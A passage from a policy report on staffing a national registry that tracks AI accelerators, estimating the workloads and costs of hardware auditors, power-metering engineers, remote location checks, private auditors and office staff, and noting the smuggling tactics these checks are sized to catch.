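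Rotation also adds time, because auditors work more slowly at sites they have never seen. Setting aside half a day per auditor for each scheduled visit lets them read the earlier reports and talk to the previous team.

| Task | Assumption | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visits | 25 sites, 2 visits, 2 auditors, 4 days | 400 |
| Checking the sample | 920 chips at 15 minutes, plus faulty servers | 83 |
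| Short-notice visits | 10 visits, 2 auditors, 3 days | 60 |
| Investigations | 12 cases, 5 person-days | 60 |
| Handover between teams | 100 auditor-visits, half a day | 50 |
| Total | | 653 |

The total workload requires 8.2 auditors if each has 80 available days, 5.4 at 120 days and 4.1 at 160. Six is a reasonable number to plan for. A much smaller team would also make rotation harder. Three auditors can form only three different pairs, compared with fifteen for a team of six. With only three, every operator would soon know all the auditors, and one resignation would leave a single pair.

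### When chips start to outweigh visits

At the 1,000-chip threshold, the scheduled visits take almost five times as long as the sample checks. At a stricter threshold, the sample checks take longer than the visits, because the sample grows while the number of visits stays the same. The next table covers two rounds a year at 15 minutes per chip, for a 90% detection probability, and excludes the extra time for faulty servers.

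| Detection threshold | Chips to check each round | Person-days a year for checks | Person-days a year for scheduled visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90 | 15 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 460 | 77 | 400 |
| 100 | 4,550 | 758 | 400 |
| 10 | 41,100 | 6,850 | 400 |

Visits and checks take equal work at a threshold of about 190 missing chips, and checks take more below that. This break-even point depends heavily on the time per check. It would fall to about 60 chips if auditors only read outside labels, at five minutes each, and rise to about 575 if they had to open every server.

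A threshold of 100 would roughly double the team, to 11 or 12 auditors if each has 120 available days. It would also burden operators, since a pair of auditors would need 28 working days in a large site's halls to check each sample of about 680 chips. A state that wants this threshold will probably have to do most of the checking remotely.

Above that range, the number of sites matters more than the number of chips. If the same 200,000 accelerators were spread across 100 buildings, the scheduled visits would take 1,600 person-days and the sample would still take about 77. A country with many small colocation centers therefore needs more auditors than one with the same number of chips in a few very large campuses. Visiting small sites once a year would save time, but a diversion from one could go unnoticed for twice as long.

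Auditors can also check all eight accelerators in a server with little extra work, because once the laptop is connected, all eight can sign in the same session. This barely helps to detect the theft of whole servers. But if somebody had taken 100 single chips from 100 different servers, checking all eight positions in each sampled server instead of just one would raise the chance of detection from 21% to about 84%.

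### The skills an auditor needs

Auditors need to know server hardware, firmware and attestation, audit sampling, and evidence handling. Few people know all four well, which is another reason to send them in pairs.

A course of a week or two can teach a newcomer where to find the labels on the most common server models and how the parts fit together. Learning to recognise a good replica takes longer. A technician who has installed or repaired hundreds of servers may notice that a case is too light, that a connector leads nowhere or that the glue under a sticker is fresh. Ansari argues that hardware for overseeing AI should aim to reveal tampering, as in IAEA verification, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. Auditors still have to spot the signs of tampering, so at least one member of each pair should have worked with servers for several years.

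Most auditors can learn to run an attestation tool in a few days. It is harder to work out why a chip has failed to give a valid signature. The cause could be outdated firmware, an expired certificate, a broken chip or fraud, and most failures will probably be innocent. Identifying the cause requires someone with a career in firmware or hardware security. One such specialist could serve the whole office, joining the more difficult visits and answering calls from the other auditors.

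Auditors can learn the sampling rules in two or three days. They inspect the servers on the list and refuse substitutes. If a manager says that a sampled server is busy and offers the one beside it, they wait or come back later, because otherwise the operator would be choosing the sample. Designing the sample takes more training, especially when there are several hardware models with different computing power, but a statistician from a university or the national statistics office could do it in a couple of weeks a year.

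Evidence handling takes two or three weeks to learn. Auditors must be able to photograph a label so that it is legible and shows which server it belongs to, seal a suspect machine, record everyone who has handled it and write down what the company's representatives said. Investigations require more skill, and someone who has spent years in customs, the police or forensic accounting will be better at interviewing people who may be lying and at tracing a shipment through several companies.

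A team of six could have three former data-center technicians, two former customs or forensic investigators and one firmware specialist. After about six weeks of training in the skills they lack, they could join visits under supervision. The registry would have to keep the technicians away from their former employers' sites for a few years. If all three came from the country's largest operator, only the investigators and the firmware specialist could inspect its data centers during that time. The registry should therefore hire from several companies and perhaps from abroad.

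## Power-metering engineers: checking declarations against electricity use

Auditors visit each site in the reference state a few times a year and check about one accelerator in 435 per round, whereas an electricity meter covers every machine in the building all year. Power accounting means comparing a site's measured electricity use with what engineers would expect its declared accelerators to use. If an operator declares 2,500 accelerators and the site draws enough power for 6,000, the registry should find out why.

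Measuring electricity use is the easy part, because the utility already has a meter at the grid connection. Working out how much power the declared accelerators should be using is much harder.

### The formula

Engineers can calculate a site's expected power P as follows:

P = k × (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) + P_other

Here n₁ is the number of accelerators of the first model and p₁ is the power each one draws at its current load. n₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for the second model, and so on. The overhead factor k covers everything the accelerators need to run, such as the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. P_other is the power drawn by unrelated loads, such as offices or a hall of ordinary web servers.

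The numbers of accelerators come from the operator's declaration. The overhead factor, k, is the product of three multipliers. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the environmental cost of AI video, uses 1.53 for the rest of the server and 1.14 for other IT equipment, both from the research organisation Epoch AI. The third multiplier is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI data centers in the United States in 2023. Multiplying the three gives a k of about 2, so a chip that draws 1 kilowatt adds about 2 kilowatts to the site's load, as in the reference state.

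PUE varies with the climate, the cooling system and the age of the building. *Measured from the feed* uses a European mean of 1.49, and the European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) puts the current average at 1.6. An engineer who assumed 1.49 for one of the reference state's large sites would expect 78 megawatts, see 60 on the meter and conclude that about 7,000 accelerators were missing. The registry should therefore measure PUE at every site, with a second meter on the supply to the IT equipment.

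The power per chip is the least certain term. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses the manufacturer's rated maximum, which is reasonable for estimating peak demand but too high for a typical day. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from a US national laboratory with published benchmark data for servers containing eight Nvidia H100s. Each server was rated at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, but drew 1.8 when idle, 8.4 in a stress test, and an average of 4.6 to 7.8 in training runs, depending on the model and settings. Estimates based on the rating were wrong by 27–37% on average, and a statistical model fitted to the measurements was still wrong by 11.4%.

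### How many accelerators an error can hide

If each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, a 1% meter error at a large site drawing 60 megawatts could hide 300 accelerators (600 kilowatts). A 5% error in the expected power could hide 1,500 (3 megawatts). The table gives the number of accelerators that errors of different sizes could hide.

| Error | Small site (5 MW) | Large site (60 MW) | Whole state (400 MW) |
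|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | 60 | 400 |
| 1% | 25 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 125 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| 11.4% | 285 | 3,420 | 22,800 |

The figures for the whole state assume that the error has the same direction at every site. If a 5% error were independent at each of the 25 sites, some errors would cancel out and the total error would be about 3,400 accelerators instead of 10,000. But many sites use the same chips, so a wrong figure for a popular chip would affect all of them.

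The registry aims to detect 1,000 missing accelerators, which together draw 2 megawatts. That is 0.5% of the state's load and 3.3% of a large site's, so the error in a power estimate could easily hide the loss. At a small site, it is 40% of the load, and even a rough estimate would reveal it. Power accounting is therefore most useful at the small sites, where auditors check only about six chips a round.

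Power data can reveal gross understatement, such as an operator declaring only half its accelerators, and large sites that nobody declared. It can't rule out that a thousand chips are missing from the country, so the registry shouldn't reduce the auditors' sample just because the electricity figures look right.

### Idle chips and changing loads

An idle H100 server uses less than a quarter of the power of a busy one. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) assumes that data-center GPUs are idle 35% of the time. If 35% of a site's servers were idle and the rest drew 7.8 kilowatts each, the average per server would fall to 5.7 kilowatts, a drop of 27%. At a large site, an engineer could mistake that drop for the loss of about 8,000 accelerators. Idle chips that keep an AI model loaded also draw about 40 watts more on average than those that don't.

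The opposite mistake is more useful to a smuggler. If 1,000 of the 30,000 accelerators at a large site disappeared, the operator could keep the meter reading the same by giving the remaining 29,000 enough extra work to draw just 3.4% more power each.

Fixing the load is a better check than asking for activity logs, which the operator controls. The operator runs a stress test on every accelerator in one hall while the engineers read that hall's meter. For 250 servers like the ones Newkirk and colleagues describe, they would expect 2.1 megawatts. If ten servers were missing, the reading would be 84 kilowatts, or 4%, lower. A one-hour test would interrupt customers' work and cost about $4,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour. That is cheap enough to do at a few sites a year, though customers will object if it happens often.

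A stress test doesn't show what is using the power. A household fan heater draws about 2 kilowatts, the same as an accelerator with its share of cooling, and data-center builders already test new halls with large banks of heaters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 1,000 would be worth roughly $31 million. If a smuggler removed 1,000 H100s and ran 2 megawatts of heaters in their place for a year, the heaters would use 17,520 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $1.8 million at an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour. The smuggler could afford that, but would have to hide the heaters from the auditors.

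### On-site generation and mixed tenants

A meter at the grid connection misses any electricity the site generates itself. If a large site took 50 megawatts from the grid and 10 from its own gas turbines, the grid meter alone would miss the power for 5,000 accelerators. Engineers need a meter on every generator and solar array, and they can check the turbine readings against fuel deliveries. Batteries need meters that record both charging and discharging. Over a month the two nearly cancel out, so monthly totals are easier to interpret than readings from a single hour.

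The size of the grid connection is a poor substitute for metered use. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that operators typically contract for the highest load the site could theoretically reach, which is well above its average load. The contract still sets an upper limit, so a site with a 5-megawatt connection and no generators can't be running 30,000 accelerators.

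Colocation centers are harder to check because P_other can be most of the load. Suppose a small site draws 5 megawatts, of which about 2.5 goes to tenants' web servers. A 10% error in estimating the web servers' use would hide 125 accelerators. Metering each tenant separately solves this, and many landlords already do so for billing. The tenant would then declare its accelerators and the landlord would supply the electricity figure, so both would have to lie for a false declaration to pass.

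Not every landlord can give a detailed breakdown of electricity use. While the EU was preparing its data-center database, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked the European Commission to clarify what information colocation operators would be able to disclose. A registry could set a date after which every new tenant contract must allow separate metering.

### Finding undeclared sites

Undeclared sites are the main gap in the auditors' sampling. The host state has an advantage over a foreign agency in finding them because it can require its utilities to supply grid data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers espionage as a way to obtain another country's grid data.

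An analyst would look for customers with a high, steady load day and night. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), facilities of about 10 megawatts are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and detection gets much harder below that. A 100-kilowatt load is no different from that of millions of ordinary businesses. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, 10 megawatts would supply 5,000 of them, while a hidden site with 1,000 would draw only 2 megawatts and be much harder to detect.

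Other businesses also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, the largest up to 500 megawatts. The registry would have to rule out each of these customers once, through business records or a short visit, and then watch for new ones.

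Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over trying to detect secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to train models across many small sites. A registry should therefore check customs and delivery records first, then search electricity data.

### Telling what the chips are doing

Most of the recent research on power measurement is about identifying what accelerators are computing. A registry doesn't need this information to keep an inventory, but the findings show how much a power reading can reveal.

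Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation a site could run without raising suspicion, even if the inspector had a perfect meter. On Nvidia A100s, they measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the number format. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work, which is possible because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

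Recognising training is more promising. Thousands of chips training one model alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers looked for this rhythm in simulated data. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but they still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

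Ansari noted in April that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. The October simulations provide one, but nobody appears to have confirmed it at a real multi-GPU site. Batteries could also weaken the signal. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) points out that storage can smooth power fluctuations before they reach the grid connection.

Sensors inside the server give a clearer signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200. But fitting such sensors to 25,000 servers would be a far larger project than the registry. A registry meant to detect training should start with one fast meter at each large site, since billing meters usually record only every 15 or 30 minutes.

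### Choosing and sealing the meters

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62053-22 defines accuracy classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S for electricity meters used with large loads. The number in each class name is the maximum percentage error over the meter's main working range. IEC 62053-21 covers the less accurate classes 0.5, 1 and 2. At a 60-megawatt site, a class 0.2S meter could be wrong by up to 120 kilowatts, the power used by 60 accelerators.

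High-voltage connections also need transformers that reduce the current and voltage to levels the meter can handle, and these add errors. If the meter and both kinds of transformer are each within 0.2%, the total error could be about 0.6%, or 180 accelerators. This is small compared with the uncertainty about load and cooling, so paying for a better meter would achieve little.

Engineers first study the site's electrical diagram and walk the cable routes to make sure no supply bypasses the meters. They choose metering points at each grid connection, at each generator and battery, on the supply to the IT equipment, and on the supply to each large tenant. Licensed electricians install any missing meters. The engineers then compare every meter with a portable reference instrument and put numbered seals on the meters and transformers. They also need to check the transformers, because someone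 could change the reading without touching the meter by installing a transformer with a different ratio.

Readings should go straight from the meter or the utility to the registry, so that the operator can't edit them. Utilities have a financial reason to prevent meters from reading low, which helps against operators who hide extra accelerators. They have no such reason to prevent meters from reading high, which an operator would want if some of its declared accelerators were missing. The registry's own checks should look for both errors.

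### Engineers for 25 sites

Setting up the system would take about 260 person-days in the first year. Two engineers would each spend ten days on a large site and four on a small one, including office work. All the figures are estimates, including those below for the yearly workload after the first year.

| Task | Assumption | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Meter and seal checks, large sites | 5 sites, 2 engineers, 5 days | 50 |
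| Meter and seal checks, small sites | 20 sites, 2 engineers, 3 days | 120 |
| Monthly power accounts | 25 sites, 12 months, half a day | 150 |
| Following up anomalies | 20 cases, 3 days | 60 |
| New or altered connections | 10 changes, 2 engineers, 2 days | 40 |
| Search for undeclared sites | 4 reviews, 10 days | 40 |
| Updating figures for new chips | | 30 |
| Total | | 490 |

The estimate of 20 anomalies is based on the assumption that one in 15 monthly comparisons needs more than a phone call to explain. A stricter alarm level would raise that number quickly. The registry needs four engineers if each has 120 days a year for these tasks, as the auditors do for inspections, or three if each has 160 days. Stress tests would add perhaps six person-days each.

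Other public bodies can do part of the work. The national metrology institute, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has reference instruments and people who know how to use them. If it did the 170 days of meter and seal checks, three engineers would be enough at 120 days each. The grid operator can supply the readings, the connection diagrams and the list of large customers. The electricity regulator may already have the legal power to demand this information and enter substations. Borrowed engineers or contractors could do most of the first-year surveys, which would otherwise need two more people for a year.

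The registry should do the monthly accounts and the anomaly analysis itself. Both require the confidential list of declared accelerators, and the grid operator may be reluctant to accuse one of its largest customers.

At least two of the engineers should have experience with high-voltage metering and permission to work near live equipment. Most utilities employ people with these skills, so they should be easier to find than firmware specialists. One engineer should understand data-center cooling well enough to tell whether a rise in PUE came from a hot month or a false declaration. Another should be comfortable with statistics and large sets of meter readings. A few weeks with the hardware auditors would teach the engineers how servers behave when idle, busy or faulty.

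### Existing energy registers and their costs

Several governments already collect data-center energy figures. In the EU, sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report to a European database, as CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres* explains. That much power can run fewer than 300 accelerators of 1 kilowatt each, so the threshold would be low enough for a compute registry. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) require reports to include each site's name, location, owner and operator. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and the EU, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), but a national authority with access to the individual reports would already have a list of sites and their energy use.

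The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many staff run the database. Under its 2026 draft, the system would automatically generate a sustainability label for each site. The Commission says this puts no additional burden on member states or operators, but the states would still have to verify the reports. The law firm Philip Lee gives 15 August 2027 as the date for the first labels.

The German government estimated the costs of its own register in a 2023 bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Steigerung der Energieeffizienz und zur Änderung des Energiedienstleistungsgesetzes*. The bill allows €200,000 to set up the register and a tenth of a post in each of the 16 federal states, or 1.6 posts in all. At the bill's average staff cost for the states, those posts would cost about €110,000 a year. The bill's summary gives federal staff costs only for the whole law. Data centers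 would spend an estimated €29.2 million a year on their information and reporting duties.

A tenth of a post is about 22 working days a year, which is enough to chase late reports and question strange figures, but hardly enough to inspect meters. The four engineers in the reference state would do work that the German estimate doesn't seem to cover, so 1.6 posts is a better guide to the staff needed to receive energy declarations than to the staff needed to check them. A compute registry could copy one feature of the bill, which treats tenants who run at least 50 kilowatts of IT equipment in someone else's data center as a separate category with their own duty to report.

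The US EIA's survey of commercial buildings describes the building stock as a whole, and Koopmanschap and Barten use it to show which cooling equipment is unusual. In 2018, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An analyst could use such figures to decide which buildings to examine more closely, but would still need the utility's customer records to find their addresses.

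## Remote checks and private auditors in place of government inspectors

Auditors in the reference state spend 400 person-days on scheduled visits: 100 at the data centers, 100 on travel, and 200 on documents and reports. Replacing visits with video calls saves the travel but not the paperwork, so it will save less than one might expect. The registry could also hand the visits to private firms, but the state would then have to check the firms.

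### Cameras and video calls

The IAEA watches nuclear material between inspections with fixed cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest something similar for data centers. Each camera would carry a cryptographic certificate showing which device the footage came from, and would be in view of another camera. Laser scanners could keep a separate record of movement, so that anyone feeding AI-generated video to the auditors would have to fake the scanner data too.

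Cameras would cost the reference state about $1.9 million, assuming two per aisle at $3,000 each, including installation. The state would have a little over 300 aisles if each rack held four servers and each aisle 20 racks. Staff would also need about 200 person-days a year to review footage, half as many as for the visits, if software flagged 20 events a day across the country and each took ten minutes.

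A fixed camera can show a server leaving the hall, but it can't read most serial numbers or show that someone has taken a chip out of its case. Cameras are more useful in a warehouse, where sealed boxes are supposed to stay still and any movement justifies a phone call.

In a video walkthrough, an employee of the operator carries the camera and the auditor gives directions. Avellar and Grunewald recommend unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just read out or to open a particular rack. The auditor sees labels, serial numbers and management screens much as they would on a visit. If two auditors spent one day on documents and another on the call and the report, they would need four person-days instead of eight.

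However, an auditor on a video call can't feel that a case is too light or connect a trusted laptop to the server. Replicas with genuine stickers, like those in the Super Micro indictment, might look convincing on a screen. The auditor should therefore have some servers switched on and tested by attestation during the call. Avellar and Grunewald rate both forms of video as moderately effective and on-site inspection as highly effective, which seems fair.

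### Asking for a chip back

Inspectors can also avoid travel by having owners send chips to them. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. A host state could run the same scheme and have chips sent to its own office.

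They argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centers already replace failed chips and BIS could lend spares. That holds for occasional requests. But if the reference state checked its whole sample by having chips sent in, it would recall 920 a year, about as many as its operators replace because of faults. Removing one chip from an eight-chip server also stops the other seven, and where several accelerators share a board, the operator may have to send the whole board.

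Returns also move work from the auditors to the staff who receive the chips, who have to log each one, check it for a swapped label, install it in a test server, run attestation and send it back. At two hours per chip, 920 returns would take about 307 person-days, compared with 83 for checking the same sample on site.

The method is better suited to testing one suspect operator. If 1,000 of the 2,500 chips at a small site were missing, five requests would have a 92% chance of including at least one missing chip. The weak point is the 48-hour deadline, which a smuggler might meet by flying a chip back from a nearby country. Avellar and Grunewald would require the operator to use an established courier, whose records make it harder to hide where the parcel started.

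### What a response time can prove

Location checks use the fact that a signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. If the round trip takes T milliseconds, the signal can have travelled for at most half that time in each direction, so the greatest possible distance D in kilometers is:

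D = 200 × T/2

A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometers. Every extra millisecond, whatever its cause, widens the circle by 100.

Brass and Aarne give an example in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. A signal from a data center in Tokyo reaches a landmark server in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip that sent it must be within 933 kilometers of Osaka and therefore outside China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which only places the chip within 4,848 kilometers of Osaka. That area includes both China and Japan, so the owner has failed to show that the chip is outside China, and somebody has to find out why.

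*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence", because a dishonest host can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than the physical limit. In its tests, the circle had a radius of 79 kilometers where landmarks were dense and 298 kilometers where the nearest was farther away. Both circles are small enough to show that a chip is in the right part of the world, but too large to distinguish a declared data center from a warehouse across town. A circle with a 298-kilometer radius around Kuala Lumpur reaches almost to Singapore.

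Timing the response shows when a check has been relayed to a distant chip, which attestation alone misses, because a chip 3,000 kilometers away adds at least 30 milliseconds to the round trip. With a landmark server nearby, auditors would have less need to unplug servers and test them one at a time.

Smugglers could also use a fast private cable to make a distant chip seem nearer. This can fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, because ordinary traffic takes detours. IAPS puts the rent for such a cable at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a 1,000-mile line would cost between $100,000 and $1.5 million a month, which someone holding $31 million worth of smuggled chips might pay. Calculating distance from the strict limit of 200 kilometers per millisecond avoids most of this problem, but more chips that are where their owners say they are will then fail the check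 because their traffic took a slow route.

A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to make an ordinary computer answer remote checks in the chip's place. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia's key is on the chip and very hard to extract.

The landmarks also need protection. The IAPS paper cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them moved the estimated location by about 700 kilometers. If the host state ran all the landmarks, a foreign government would have little reason to trust the results. Renting the landmarks from several cloud companies and sending the readings to both governments at once would help.

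### Silent chips

In principle, software could check all 200,000 chips every day, which no team of auditors could do. But a chip can respond only when it is installed, powered and connected. At the 3.83% fault rate of the production cluster described earlier, about 7,700 of the reference state's chips would not respond because of faults, and a smuggler could report 1,000 missing chips as broken.

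The auditors would then need to concentrate on the silent chips. If 1,000 chips were missing, about 8,700 would be silent, and by the sampling formula, 19 physical checks among them would give a 90% chance of detection. The same chance would take 460 checks if the missing chips could be anywhere. If 100 chips were missing, the sample would fall from 4,550 to about 175.

These savings depend on nearly every chip supporting the checks. If half the stock were too old to support them, a smuggler would take chips from that half, and auditors would need to sample about 230 chips from it for the 1,000-chip threshold.

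Network problems can also distort the measurements. An unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends taking about 20 measurements in a row and keeping only the fastest, since congestion can slow a reply but not speed it up. It also recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. Even so, if one chip in 1,000 failed in a given week, the registry would have 200 cases to explain.

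### What the network would cost

Avellar and Grunewald cite Brass and Aarne as estimating under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. But the original IAPS report estimates that setting up the whole system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million, assuming at most "several dozen" servers that each cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Three dozen servers for three years would cost between $270,000 and $810,000. Brass and Aarne call their server prices extremely tentative.

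The larger range seems to come from later assumptions. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to exactly $2.5 million to $12.5 million. Both the number of servers and the price of each have risen. Using more servers makes the location estimates more precise. The implementation outline cites studies that needed 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States for an accuracy of about 100 kilometers, whereas Brass and Aarne mainly wanted to rule out a few forbidden countries.

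These costs are for a worldwide network, which Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to build. A single host state might need ten landmarks, which would cost $65,000 a year at the original's highest running cost or $250,000 at the later price. Neither figure seems to include staff to investigate the failures.

Estimates of how soon the system could be ready also differ. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while Scher and Thiergart give two to four years.

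According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from its response times to Nvidia's servers. As of September 2026 they described the software as still in development, with a first release reportedly planned for Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia presents the software as opt-in. A smuggler would not opt in, so the registry would have to make its use a condition of the operator's licence. The registry would also need the raw timings so that it could check locations itself instead of relying on the company that sells the chips.

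### Private auditors

BIS makes about 1,500 checks on foreign users a year and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, therefore propose that importers of AI chips hire accredited auditors. BIS would accredit the firms, approve their audit plans and penalise any firm that did not carry out its plan. The firms could be accountants, testing companies such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, or new companies. Competing on price would give them a reason to find cheaper methods than site visits.

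They estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips, with more visits to larger sites, would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips (0.005% of the purchase price), or roughly $3,000 per inspection. At an assumed fee of $1,000 per person-day, that would buy three person-days, compared with the eight allowed for a scheduled visit in the reference state. Their estimate implies either lower fees or much shorter inspections.

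Scaled to 200,000 chips, their rate means 168 inspections a year, at a cost of about $500,000. The reference state's timetable covers every site within six months with 50 visits a year. Random inspections require many more visits because some sites are selected again before others have been selected once, but operators can't prepare for them as easily.

Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the operators they audit pay them. A firm that reports missing chips may lose the client, so it has a reason to act like the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Super Micro case.

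Financial auditing has long used the same arrangement. The World Bank's *Audit Oversight to Enhance Trust and Transparency in Corporate Financial Statements* (2019) describes conflicts of interest and skewed incentives in company reporting, which independent auditors are supposed to correct. Their work often falls short even in a country with a strong regulator. The Edge Singapore reports that none of the Big Four accountancy firms in the UK met the regulator's 90% target for audit quality, and that the regulator had imposed fines worth millions of pounds. Auditors also told the newspaper that looking for fraud was not part of their job. Chip auditors would have to look for fraud, and their contracts should require it.

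The comparison is a little unfair to chip auditors, because financial auditors have to judge matters such as what a doubtful loan is worth, while chip auditors check whether a chip is in its server. Chip auditors' work is therefore easier to re-check, and the small random re-check that outsiders could run on the registry would work just as well on a firm. The registry could also collect the fees, choose the firm for each site at random and pay every firm the same rate, so that no operator could reward a lenient firm.

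Choosing auditors at random requires several firms. Scheduled visits, sample checks and handovers in the reference state come to 533 person-days a year, enough work for four or five auditors but hardly enough to keep two firms in business. The firms would also have to hire from the same small pool of server technicians and firmware specialists as the registry. Host states could enlarge the market by recognising one another's accreditations.

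The confidentiality problem is harder to solve. An auditor sees rack maps, customer names and how fast a company is expanding, and a large auditing firm may also be advising that company's rival. Operators may reasonably prefer a government inspector bound by secrecy law. The registry could bar a firm from selling other services to the sites it audits, but in a small market that might exclude the only qualified bidder.

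The state also needs people who can judge the work. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three full-time staff for two to five months to start the program and 6 to 14 to run it well. The reference state needs only six hardware auditors to do all the auditing itself. Its program would be far smaller than BIS's, but some of the work, such as writing standards and handling appeals, takes almost as much effort with fewer chips.

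The state could keep the ten short-notice visits and the investigations, which take 120 person-days, and use them partly to test the firms' findings. Accreditation would take another 40 days and reading reports 25, for a total of 185 person-days, so the state would need two auditors instead of six. Operators would pay about $530,000 a year at $1,000 per person-day. With only one pair of auditors, an illness could stop the state's re-checks for months.

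Going below two would be a mistake, because reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Commerce OIG (2026), an audit by the US Commerce Department's inspector general, found that BIS did not consistently review completed post-shipment checks within its own time limits, or use them effectively to hold potential violators accountable. Private auditors would have sent BIS more reports to read. They also depend on documents such as end-use certificates, which NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out are companies' statements about themselves.

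### Reworking the 400 person-days

Video is easiest to justify at small sites, where electricity data would already reveal a large loss. If auditors replaced one of the two yearly visits at each of the 20 small sites with a video walkthrough, and one walkthrough in five led to a three-day visit by two people, the 400 person-days would fall to 344.

With working location checks, auditors could visit all 25 sites once a year. Halfway between visits, they would inspect the sampled silent chips by video at about ten sites. Running the checks might take 50 person-days a year, and handling alarms another 50, excluding brief network faults, which software would have to clear without staff. Inspecting each silent chip would take 45 minutes, the same as inspecting a faulty server on site. All of these figures are estimates. The table includes the sample checks because location checks change them most.

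| Work at the 1,000-chip threshold (person-days a year) | All on site | Video at small sites | Video and location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled on-site visits | 400 | 240 | 200 |
| Video walkthroughs | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Visits after walkthroughs | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| Running location checks | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Sample checks | 83 | 83 | 10 |
| Total | 483 | 427 | 362 |

Location checks save 121 person-days, about one auditor's work, compared with doing everything on site. If the state had to pay $250,000 a year for landmarks, saving one post would not justify installing them.

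The case for remote checks is much stronger at a threshold of 100 missing chips. Doing every check on site would take about 1,200 person-days a year, including the extra time for faulty servers. With location checks, and a walkthrough at every site between visits, it would take about 520, close to what the state would need at the 1,000-chip threshold without them. A registry could therefore start with auditors and a few video calls, require location software on new chips, and lower its threshold once most of the stock supports location checks.

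## Lawyers, database staff and analysts, and the difficulty of hiring technical staff

A state with five data centers needs nearly the same law, database and agreements with foreign governments as a state with fifty. Remote checks and private auditors can replace some visits, but they add to the office work, because staff have to write the licence conditions, store the readings and follow up on failures. The reference state needs about seven office staff: two lawyers, three database and security staff and two analysts. These numbers and the workloads they are based on are estimates.

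### The duty to declare and the power to enter

The lawyers' first task is to write down who must declare what, and when. Norway already has a simple version in its digital ministry's data-center regulation, *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), which requires operators to register with the communications authority, Nkom, before they start business. The threshold is 0.5 megawatts, enough for about 250 accelerators. But according to Datacenter Forum, the rules do not cover servers that tenants have placed in the building, so a compute registry that copied them would miss those chips. The registry's law should require whoever holds the accelerators to declare them, and require landlords to name their tenants.

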